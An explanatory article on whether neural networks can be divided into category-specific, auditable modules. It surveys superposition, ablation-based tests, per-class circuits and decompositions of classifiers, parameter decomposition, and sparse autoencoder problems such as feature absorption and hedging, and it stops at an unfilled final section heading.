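# Can neural network representations be separated into category-specific modules that can be audited?

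## What a category-specific, auditable module would be

A neural network takes numbers that encode an image or a passage of text and transforms them, through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons, into a label or a guess at the next word. Developers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons. Nobody specifies what each weight is for, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Some hope that the inside of a network divides into categories people already use, with one part for animals and another for vehicles, or one for code and another for medicine. If it does, an auditor could examine and test the medicine part, and remove it if necessary, without changing the rest.

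### Features and the neurons that carry them

Each neuron in a layer turns an input into a number, its activation. A layer of 500 neurons therefore produces a list of 500 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of 500 dimensions, the activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "contains a wheel" or "is written in French". Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. If feature *i* has direction *w*ᵢ and is present with strength *f*ᵢ, the layer's activations *h* are a weighted sum:

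*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d *w*_d

The definition of a feature is less precise than the formula suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It uses the third without committing to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still lists the lack of a satisfying formal definition as an open question. It also reports that the strong claim that every concept is a direction is false for some models, though the weaker claim that some concepts are directions has decent support.

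If every feature had its own neuron, dividing a network into modules would mostly mean sorting its neurons. Some neurons in image models come close to this. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesised to excite it show whiskers and shiny bonnets rather than some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Such neurons are called "polysemantic". They make it hard to study a network piece by piece, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider one by one.

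In the layer after the car detector, the network unexpectedly spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, a term that now means storing more features than there are neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with two neurons and three features, which is small enough to do by hand. We can call the features "wheel", "whisker" and "piano key" and point them 120 degrees apart: wheel at (1, 0), whisker at (−½, √3/2) and piano key at (−½, −√3/2). To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activations with its direction and set any negative result to zero. A picture with only a wheel gives activations (1, 0) and raw readings of 1, −½ and −½, which become 1,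 0 and 0, so the readout is exact. With a wheel and a whisker at equal strength, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so the right features show up at half strength. With all three at equal strength, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as for a blank picture, so no decoder can tell the two pictures apart.

So the scheme is useful when features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

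This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find categories in separate places. Car and dog features rarely need to be read out together, so they can share a neuron with little interference. Wheels and car doors appear in the same photographs and would interfere if they shared one. If the toy geometry carries over to large networks, the pressure to save space tends to mix features from different categories, so removing one feature can damage another. In the example, switching off the first neuron to delete "wheel" lowers the whisker readout for a picture of a whisker from 1 to ¾.

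Neurons that respond to several features do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular. A cleanly separated part of a network can therefore look mixed when examined one neuron at a time. For that reason, a module here means a set of features, neurons or weights that does one job and that someone can test or remove largely on its own.

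### Why anyone wants modules

A software system can be divided into modules and still be no easier to understand. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the classic argument for modules, expected them to bring three benefits: separate teams could work with little communication, one module could change drastically without the others, and people could study a system one module at a time. He then divided the same small indexing program in two ways. The first version had a module for each processing step (read, shift, sort, print). In the second, each module hid one design decision from the rest. Changing how the program stores lines of text in memory would mean changing every module in the first version but only one in the second. A reader of the first version also could not understand the output module without knowing the input, shifting and sorting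 modules, so the system "will only be comprehensible as a whole". Yet the two versions could be identical once assembled into running code.

Modules would greatly reduce how much of a neural network an auditor has to understand at once, since nobody can hold billions of weights in mind. An auditor who only wanted to know whether a model knows hazardous chemistry could examine just the chemistry module. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) lists substituting and excluding modules among the operations that, in engineering theory, only modular systems allow. An auditor would care most about excluding modules, because the developer could then release the model without the chemistry module.

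The analogy is flawed because Parnas's program had programmers who agreed on the interfaces before they wrote any code, and a trained network has no such programmers. The network does have visible pieces, such as neurons, layers and attention heads (the components that move information between words in a language model), but Sharkey and colleagues conclude that these pieces do not match the units in which the network computes.

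### Kinds and parts

A category is a class of inputs or topics that people name, such as "vehicle" or "medicine". People confuse two relations when they talk about what belongs to a category. In an is-a relation, one kind falls under a broader kind, as a car is a vehicle. In a part-whole relation, one thing is a piece of another, as a wheel is part of a car but not a kind of car.

A network should represent the relations differently. Every picture of a car is a picture of a vehicle, so a "vehicle" feature should be on whenever a "car" feature is. But the features for a part and its whole can each be on without the other. A picture may show a loose wheel in a scrapyard, or a car from above with no wheels visible.

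An image model might have features for car, wheel and door, in a slight variation on the InceptionV1 detector. The car feature belongs in a vehicle module. The wheel feature probably does too, though shopping trolleys and potter's wheels make that less certain. The door feature helps the model recognise both cars and houses. If the vehicle module includes it, removing the module damages the recognition of houses, but if the module excludes it, part of what the model uses to recognise cars lies outside the module. Shared parts therefore leave no clean boundary for the module, which is a more serious problem than deciding how broad the module should be, the problem that is-a relations raise.

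### Four tests

Most of the tests use ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing what changes in the network's behaviour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of ablation method can materially change the result. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results that way in *Interpretability in the Wild* and instead replaced each output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set. For a car module, averaging over photographs of all kinds removes the information that a vehicle is present, while averaging over photographs of vehicles preserves it.

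*M* is the whole network, *C* is the proposed module, and *P*ₖ(*S*) is performance on category *k* when only the components in *S* are on.

A *selective* module responds to its category and to little else. Testing for selectivity requires only a record of when the module is active, not ablation, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a unit that activates for cars may contribute little to recognising them. In image classifiers, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that a neuron's selectivity for a class predicts reasonably well how much it matters to particular classes. But *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. Class selectivity turned out to be unnecessary, and in some cases learning it made the networks worse.

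A module is *sufficient* if it can do its category's work alone, so that *P*ₖ(*C*) ≈ *P*ₖ(*M*). This test follows research on circuits, subnetworks responsible for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They isolated 26 attention heads, about 1.1% of the available combinations of head and word position, that do most of the task. However, any claim of sufficiency is relative to the components left on. In this study, the network's other main components, its MLP layers, stayed on throughout, and the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are switched off.

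A module is *independent* if removing it leaves the other categories intact, meaning that *P*ⱼ(*M* without *C*) ≈ *P*ⱼ(*M*) for every other category *j*. Each category has to be compared separately. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) recounts a finding that removing a class-selective neuron from an image classifier can hurt a class other than the one it responds to, while gains on other classes leave overall accuracy unchanged.

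A module has *coverage* if nothing relevant to the category lies outside it. A module can pass a sufficiency test without having coverage. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. If we find only one, it passes the test and the other goes unnoticed. They found something similar in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads take over the copying of names only when the regular heads are turned off. A practical way to test coverage is to remove the candidate module and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. If it can, the module lacks coverage. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this test for circuits.

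The reverse inference is unsafe. Removing the wheel feature alone may make car recognition collapse, but that doesn't show that the feature contained everything about cars. A sufficiency test catches this error because the wheel feature alone can't identify a car. Both tests are needed, and even together they cover only the inputs someone tried. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) formally states a stricter version from the circuit literature. For every possible subset *K* of the candidate module, the candidate and the whole network must still perform alike after *K* is removed from both.

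*Evaluating Explanations* also notes that the criteria for circuits conflict and that there may be no circuit that satisfies them all. The same is true of modules. For example, image models detect curves in their early layers and use those curve detectors to recognize wheels. Adding the detectors to the vehicle module improves its sufficiency but undermines its selectivity and independence, because cats have curves too. Any real division will probably have to allow some shared components that belong to no category, and it is hard to decide how many.

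A structural difference between the parts for two categories is also not enough to show that each part is specialized. Makou and colleagues had language models perform one copying task on words of different frequency, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for rare and common words differed in structure but also worked on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The team calls this phantom specialization. To check that their tests could detect real specialization, they trained small networks on a task with two separate rules, and the same tests did find a difference. Evidence for a vehicle module should therefore include a test of that module on another category, such as animals.

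A person must also be able to understand a module's contents. A block of weights could pass all four tests and still be useless for inspection, because an auditor could remove it without being able to understand what is in it. *NeurCAM* (2024) uses Murdoch and colleagues' definition of modularity, which requires that a user can interpret a meaningful portion of the model's prediction process independently of the rest. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) automatically found specialised groups of neurons by damaging them and measuring the drop in accuracy, but its method was not designed to identify what each group does. A good verbal label is also insufficient, since, as Shi and colleagues caution, the network may not use a feature that people can describe well.

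### Found or built in

Researchers can look for modules in a network trained purely for performance, or developers can build them in through the architecture or the training objective.

Early searches for modules looked at the connections between neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) defined a module as a group of neurons with strong connections inside and weak ones outside, and found that trained networks usually split into such groups better than randomly initialised ones. However, a tightly connected group need not correspond to a nameable category such as vehicles. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) judged that attempts to partition trained networks had had very limited success. Later searches mostly look for directions instead of neurons, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

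Modules can be designed into a network before it is trained. In Salatiello's formal version, one function selects some modules for each input and another combines their outputs. Mixture-of-experts language models have this form, with a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many subnetworks. This design guarantees separate modules but not what each will learn in training. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a less rigid approach to networks that learn by trial and error. It penalises long connections during training so that neurons cluster, and then searches for the clusters.

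Sharkey and colleagues want networks to come out of training "pre-carved", or already divided into parts. But they report that many attempts to train for interpretable activations have reduced performance, and that superposition has returned anyway. The four tests therefore apply to modules built in during training as much as to modules found afterwards. A developer who labels a subnetwork "vehicles" still has to show that it contains the network's representations of things like wheels.

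## Cutting an image or text classifier into one module per class

A classifier is the easiest network to divide by category, because its developers have already listed the categories. It ends in one output neuron per class and picks the class whose neuron has the highest score, or logit. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, including "black widow". Taken most literally, the question is whether someone can cut out the weights that produce the "black widow" score and leave the other 999 classes working.

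### Modules for reuse and repair

To make networks easier to maintain, Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, split trained classifiers into one module per class, using four sets of small images, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing. Developers usually add or remove a class by gathering new data and retraining the whole network. With modules, Pan and Rajan could build new classifiers or swap one module for another without retraining. The recombined classifiers were at least as accurate on test images as ordinary ones.

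The pair extended the method to the convolutional networks used for photographs in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021). In *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), Rajan's laboratory describes a further step, in which developers can add a language to a translation model by adding a module. The model is a recurrent network, which processes text in sequence.

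However, successful reuse is weak evidence that classes are separated inside the network. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), from another group, considers replacing a weak classifier's module for one class with a module from a stronger classifier. Fitting the new module into the old network layer by layer takes extra work, so one option is to run the old network and the new module on the same image and use the module's final score for that class only. This would work just as well if the "module" were an entire second network.

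### Category circuits in AlexNet

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) looked more closely at which connections each class needs. They extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 classes in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

They first scored every connection. For a given class, they showed the network a few images and multiplied the activation passing through each connection by a gradient, which measures how much the class's output would change if that activation changed slightly. The product is a linear estimate of how much the connection adds to the class's output. They averaged it over the images and found that four images per class were enough for a stable ranking of the connections.

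Next they set the lowest-ranked connections to zero, first in the fully connected layers and then in the convolutional ones. To decide when to stop, they used a substitution test, in which the full network processes an image but the pruned circuit supplies the score for the target class. With a good circuit, the target class should still score highest on photographs of that class and on no others, so the measure is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. Pruning can shift all of a circuit's scores up or down, so they also fitted one constant per circuit to correct for that.

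On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5% on this measure, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network. Pruning removed 45.3% of connections on average. Some pairs of classes had clearly different circuits, but most had very similar ones.

The size of a class's circuit depends heavily on the procedure used to find it. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), an earlier conference abstract on the same network, reported that a median of just 5.0% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned score. The circuit for "black widow" therefore has no single size that every careful method would find.

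More surprisingly, the abstract also reports that the substitution score at first rose as connections were removed. At its peak, the median circuit scored 188% of the unpruned baseline with only 13.3% of its connections left. The team hypothesizes that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between interfering pathways. If so, some of the removed connections suppressed one class in favour of another. A circuit without them can be better at detecting black widows and still not explain well how AlexNet tells black widows from other spiders.

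*Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) changed the method to prune positive and negative connections separately, which preserves the balance between them. It also spread the pruning across layers according to how much damage each cut does. The resulting circuits use 6% of the network and are 2% more accurate than the original. On average, a circuit keeps about 93% of the weights in layer 1 but only 5.2% in layer 6, the first fully connected layer. The total can be as low as 6% because most of AlexNet's weights are in the fully connected layers. By layer 6, the median connection appears in only 3 of the 1,000 circuits.

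These figures rule out dividing the network by class from the first layer up. Two circuits that each keep 93% of layer 1 must share at least 86% of it. First-layer neurons are even less specific than the curve detectors that help recognise both wheels and cats, because each receives input from only a small patch of pixels, which might contain an edge or a colour. Removing the first-layer weights that serve "black widow" would therefore damage almost every class.

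Layer 6 is much more divided, though less than its median of 3 circuits per connection suggests. If the average circuit keeps 5.2% of the layer, the average connection must belong to 52 circuits, so a minority of connections must belong to a great many circuits while most belong to very few. The clearest split there is between animate and inanimate things rather than between individual classes. When the team pooled the circuits for each group, many connections in the later layers served one group almost exclusively. This suggests that classes share the early layers and separate in the later ones.

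These results come from one old network, and substitution tests only whether a circuit is sufficient. The other 999 outputs still run on the full network, so the test can't measure how deleting the circuit would affect them.

### When a decomposition counts

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that earlier work on per-class modules relied too much on test accuracy. Accuracy measures how often the modules match the correct labels, not how often they match the original network. Suppose the original network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the modules get 40 of those wrong but classify 40 others correctly that the network got wrong. Accuracy is still 90%, but 80 answers have changed. If all 80 are among the 200 most borderline images, the modules and the original network disagree on 40% of those images.

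Those cases lie near the decision boundary, the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. Lee and colleagues therefore define a contract with three conditions. If *F* is the original classifier and *F*′ is the one assembled from the components, then *F*′ must rarely disagree with *F* near the boundary:

Pr[*F*′(*x*) ≠ *F*(*x*) | *x* near the boundary] ≤ ε

For any two components, with *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ the sets of neurons they use, the overlap must be limited:

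|*S*ᵢ ∩ *S*ⱼ| / |*S*ᵢ ∪ *S*ⱼ| ≤ γ

Each component must also be smaller than the original by at least a fraction η. Without the last two conditions, a developer could copy the whole network once per class, and the copies would count as modules.

The experiments set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3. Computing the exact distance to the boundary is infeasible in a large network, so the team used the gap between the two highest logits instead and counted the 20% of inputs with the smallest gaps as borderline.

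The SAVED method starts with one full copy of the network per class. It then makes extra inputs near the decision boundary by altering an input until the predicted label flips, then repeatedly halving the distance between the two versions while keeping them on opposite sides of the boundary. It uses these inputs to learn an on-off mask for each copy that removes half of the neurons or channels but leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Finally, it checks the assembled components against the contract.

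For the text experiments, the team adapted a small version of the language model BERT for classification. The two tasks were sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes (DBPedia-14) and sorting news stories into four (AG News). The team also tried two existing pruning methods on DBPedia-14. Wanda ranks weights by their size and the activity passing through them, and the other method ranks neurons by the mutual information between their activations and the labels.

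| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, SAVED | 0.0521 | 0.3629 |
| AG News, SAVED | 0.2125 | 0.3950 |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on single weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on whole neurons | 0.3795 | 0.9885 |
| DBPedia-14, mutual information | 0.3491 | 0.8668 |

Only SAVED on DBPedia-14 passes. Pruning single weights with Wanda almost never changes an answer, but it gives every class practically the same subnetwork, which is why the overlap condition matters.

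Both vision models, the convolutional ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Masks that kept the components distinct changed too many borderline answers, and the components overlapped almost completely when the masks preserved the answers. DeiT-small came closer to passing than ResNet-34, but the comparison by architecture lists only pass or fail, without disagreement rates. Lee and colleagues think vision models spread class information over features that many classes share, which fits the AlexNet results.

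They conclude that language transformers largely keep their boundaries when divided and that vision models often do not. The claim about language transformers rests on two attempts with one small model, only one of which succeeded. They tentatively attribute the failure on AG News to its having only four classes, which means each boundary has to cover a wider range of text, but they note that the two tasks also differ in subject and vocabulary. The AG News categories may just be harder to separate. For example, a story about a chip maker's profits could reasonably go under business or technology.

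Even the passing result is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. Two components that each keep a randomly chosen half of the neurons would have an expected overlap of about one third. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14, 0.3629, is slightly above that, and it means the two components share more than half of their neurons. This rules out the possibility that all 14 components are copies of one subnetwork, but they are still far from separate.

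The contract also applies only to the assembled classifier, not to each component. On DBPedia-14, the worst component disagreed with the original on 50.72% of borderline inputs, compared with 1.65% for the best. The assembled classifier still passed because the other components' scores compensated. That may be fine for someone who wants a working classifier, but an auditor who examined only the worst component would learn little about how the original handles that class.

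### Grouping by effect instead of class

The poor results could mean that classes are the wrong place to start. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the groups from how neurons affect the output. A very active neuron may be irrelevant to the answer or even count against it, so the paper's method, CODEC, calculates every neuron's contribution to the winning logit for each image. This contribution combines how strongly the image drives the neuron with how strongly the neuron drives the logit.

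They did this for 50,000 ImageNet photographs in ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose neurons are grouped into channels that each respond to one pattern anywhere in the image. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions to get one contribution per channel per image. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. A mode is a group of channels that tend to contribute to the output together.

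The autoencoder was trained without class labels, but many of its modes matched classes, and did so more closely than single channels or modes based on activations. For "black widow", ablating 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels produced a network that could recognise only black widows, so the group came reasonably close to being both sufficient and independent. Across all 1,000 classes, ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of layers, which again suggests that classes separate only after some shared processing.

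The comparison class was chosen at random, and most ImageNet classes have little to do with spiders, so independence was easier to show. A stricter test would remove the black widow channels and then check performance on the tarantula class.

A mode can also respond to features shared by several classes. Two modes that correlate strongly with "violin" respond to features such as shiny wood and hands, which are useful for recognising a violin but also activate these modes in photographs of other classes. Melander and colleagues also tried CODEC on a vision transformer. Modes based on contributions again worked better than modes based on activations, but ablation was less effective overall than in convolutional networks.

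CODEC does without class labels, but it still measures contributions to a class's logit. Parameter decomposition drops that dependence too and divides the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for components that add up to it:

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_C

Many different sets of components would satisfy this equation. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for a set in which each input needs as few components as possible and each component is as simple as possible. In their example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights that may be scattered over several layers, but one component could contain all of them. Removing that component should affect the network's output only when the network uses the fact. In three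 toy networks where the team already knew the correct components, APD recovered them with small errors.

APD takes a lot of compute because every component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller subcomponents, each of which affects a single weight matrix and is the product of one column of numbers and one row. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, but a subcomponent of it can be stored as only 3,840 numbers. The method also trains a second network to predict which subcomponents are needed for each input, instead of keeping a preset number as APD does.

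*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) then decomposed a whole language model, though a very small one with 67 million parameters, into about 10,000 active subcomponents. The model needs an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. The paper's version of the method, VPD, uses a stricter test of which subcomponents the model can do without. Suppose one subcomponent raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together would count both as unnecessary, even though removing either alone changes the score. VPD therefore trains against an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to switch off the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, fully or partly.

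Bushnaq and colleagues raise an objection that is useful for judging methods that cut by class. They doubt that subnetworks found by learning a mask and then using it as the ablation reflect how a network really works, because these subnetworks would probably fail such a test. They were discussing earlier work, but SAVED learns and uses masks in much the same way.

VPD only partly passes its own test. When the model runs on just the pieces marked as needed, it predicts text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 12% of its training compute, depending on the cutoff. An adversary moderately degrades the predictions with 20 steps of search and ruins them with 160. The team does not think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, but these results are a good reason for caution about the claim, in its announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the approach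 is "more-or-less ready" for models people care about.

The pieces are also much smaller than a category. The ones the team traced help the model choose between "his" and "her", close brackets, or detect "it" followed by a verb like "is". The model needs all of these for both medical articles and football reports. The method can cluster subcomponents into larger components, but the team rarely used that step, and the method doesn't target subjects such as medicine. An auditor who wanted a medicine module would still have to decide which of the 10,000 pieces belong in it.

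### What the class list supplies

A classifier's list of classes largely defines the categories in advance. Andrade and Konkle could score connections for "black widow" because AlexNet has an output neuron for it. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 50,277 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, and none of them stands for medicine as a subject. The token "patient", for example, appears both in hospital notes and in advice to new parents. To find the weights for medicine, someone would have to choose a set of medical texts and measure effects on those, so the module's contents would depend partly on which texts they chose.

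Because a classifier must assign each input to one class on a list, Lee and colleagues can also test the boundary between two classes, using inputs that the classifier scores almost equally for both. A language model continuing a sentence about drug synthesis doesn't have to classify the subject as medicine or chemistry, so it has no such boundary for a decomposition to preserve.

Finally, the list of classes lets an auditor check for damage elsewhere. After removing the black widow module, the auditor can test each of the other 999 classes and know that none has been missed. A language model has no such list, so an auditor who removes a medicine module has to think of what else might have broken, such as veterinary advice, the plots of hospital dramas or the arithmetic of doses.

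## How a sparse dictionary finds features and why it breaks up categories

A language model has no list of classes to divide it by, so researchers have to find its features before they can sort them into categories. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of features without labels. They then name each dictionary entry, called a latent, by looking at the inputs that activate it. Ideally, each latent would match one feature, and an auditor could collect the medical latents and treat them as the medicine module.

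### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation *a* into a longer list *f* with one number per latent:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*a* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc)

Each row of *W*_enc is a direction. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation (minus a constant baseline, *b*_dec) with every row and adds an offset from *b*_enc. ReLU then sets negative results to zero. With a negative offset, a latent stays at zero until its direction is clearly present, and it "fires" when its value rises above zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

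*â* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to how strongly it fires. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the squared size of the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much sparsity matters. Penalizing this sum usually leads the SAE to describe each activation with few latents. The decoder's columns have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by lengthening the columns and lowering the latents' activations. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK, for example, keeps the *k* largest latent activations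 and sets the rest to zero.

These dictionaries are big. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 latents for every dimension of the activation space, or 73,728 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

The method assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, each with a positive strength. It assumes nothing about meaning or about how the network later uses the activation. The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and low activity, and the directions that best achieve both often do not match the categories a person would choose.

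### Why the "animal" latent ignores dogs

Let *p* be the direction for "animal" and *c* the direction for "dog", both of length 1 and perpendicular. Since every dog is an animal, the activation is *p* for other animals and *p* + *c* for dogs, but never *c* alone. The natural dictionary has one latent for *p* and one for *c*. When the input is a dog, both latents fire with strength 1, so they reconstruct the activation exactly and their strengths add up to 2.

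Suppose we replace the dog latent with one that points along *p* + *c*. Scaled to length 1, its direction is (*p* + *c*)/√2, so it has to fire with strength √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild a dog. The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. This requires the animal latent to be 0 for dogs, since otherwise the decoder would add *p* twice. The encoder can meet this condition by taking the dot product of the activation with a different vector for each latent. Using *p* − *c* for the animal latent gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and using √2*c* for the dog latent gives 0 for a cat and √2 for a dog.

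If 25% of inputs contain an animal and 5% contain a dog, merging the "animal" direction into the dog latent lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy. In this result, called feature absorption, the latent that looks like "animal" now means "animal other than a dog", and the dog latent carries the information that dogs are animals. Training also favors absorption in SAEs that limit the number of active latents, because merging the two directions allows another latent to be active.

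Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and reproduced it with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only alongside the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature exactly as in the animal example, but still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

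Absorption is closely related to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general latent such as "maths" with specific ones such as "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting is fairly easy to notice because each new latent has a recognisable subject, but absorption is harder because the general latent is still there and its label is nearly right.

### First letters in real language models

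Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models by studying whether a token starts with a given letter. "Short" is one kind of word that starts with S, just as a dog is one kind of animal. The right answer is also known for every token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, and compared it with the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

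No SAE matched the probes. One SAE had a latent that appeared to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent usually did.

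The team then had the model name the first letter of "short" and switched off each active latent. Switching off the "short" latent had a far larger effect than switching off any other. But if they first removed the probe's direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had an effect. So the model was using the general "starts with S" direction for this word even though the general latent was inactive.

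They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained on two other small models. They defined the absorption rate as the share of tokens, among those the probe classifies correctly, on which the general latents don't fire and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly carries the letter information instead. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents carry the information together or where the general latent fires only weakly. It also can't be measured after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a different position in the text.

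Absorption is a serious problem for modules built by collecting latents with suitable labels. An auditor who removes the "animal" latent leaves behind the information that dogs are animals, so the module lacks coverage. But removing the "dog" latent also removes part of the more general "animal" feature. The auditor could search for every latent with some component along the "animal" direction, but would first need labelled examples of animals to train a probe for that direction.

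### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Shrinking the dictionary to avoid absorption, so that it has no room for a separate dog latent, causes the opposite fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated features a latent each, it mixes some of the missing feature into the latent for the other.

To see why in the animal example, suppose there is only one latent, and it uses the same direction to read the activation and to rebuild it. If that direction is exactly *p*, the SAE reconstructs other animals perfectly but misses *c* on every dog, giving a squared error of 1 on 5% of inputs, or 0.05 on average. If the latent tilts to point along *p* + 0.24*c*, the error on dogs falls to 0.55 while the error on other animals rises to 0.05. The average over all inputs falls to 0.038, so the reconstruction term favours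 the blurred latent. In the paper's experiment with these frequencies, the trained latent also contained about a quarter as much of the rarer feature as of the common one. A higher sparsity penalty did not help, because the rarer feature appears only when the latent is already on.

Hedging can occur whenever features are correlated, even if they don't form a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. In a narrow dictionary, a latent for hospitals might therefore include a small positive amount of "nurse" and a small negative amount of "football".

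To measure hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents shifted along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. A large shift suggests that the old latents had contained some of the features that the new latents took over. The shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536. Because absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, no width is likely to avoid both. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest narrow dictionaries inside wide ones, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

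A strong sparsity penalty can also remove the specific features altogether. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption too, although here the general latent takes over from the specific ones. It considers an input on which *k* related features are active, such as "apple" and "pear", each differing from a shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. Representing them all with the shared direction saves the penalty on *k* − 1 latents but adds an error of *k*α². The two costs balance when

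λ = α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

With two active features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Above this threshold, the dictionary with the lower loss represents "fruit" but not the difference between apples and pears.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

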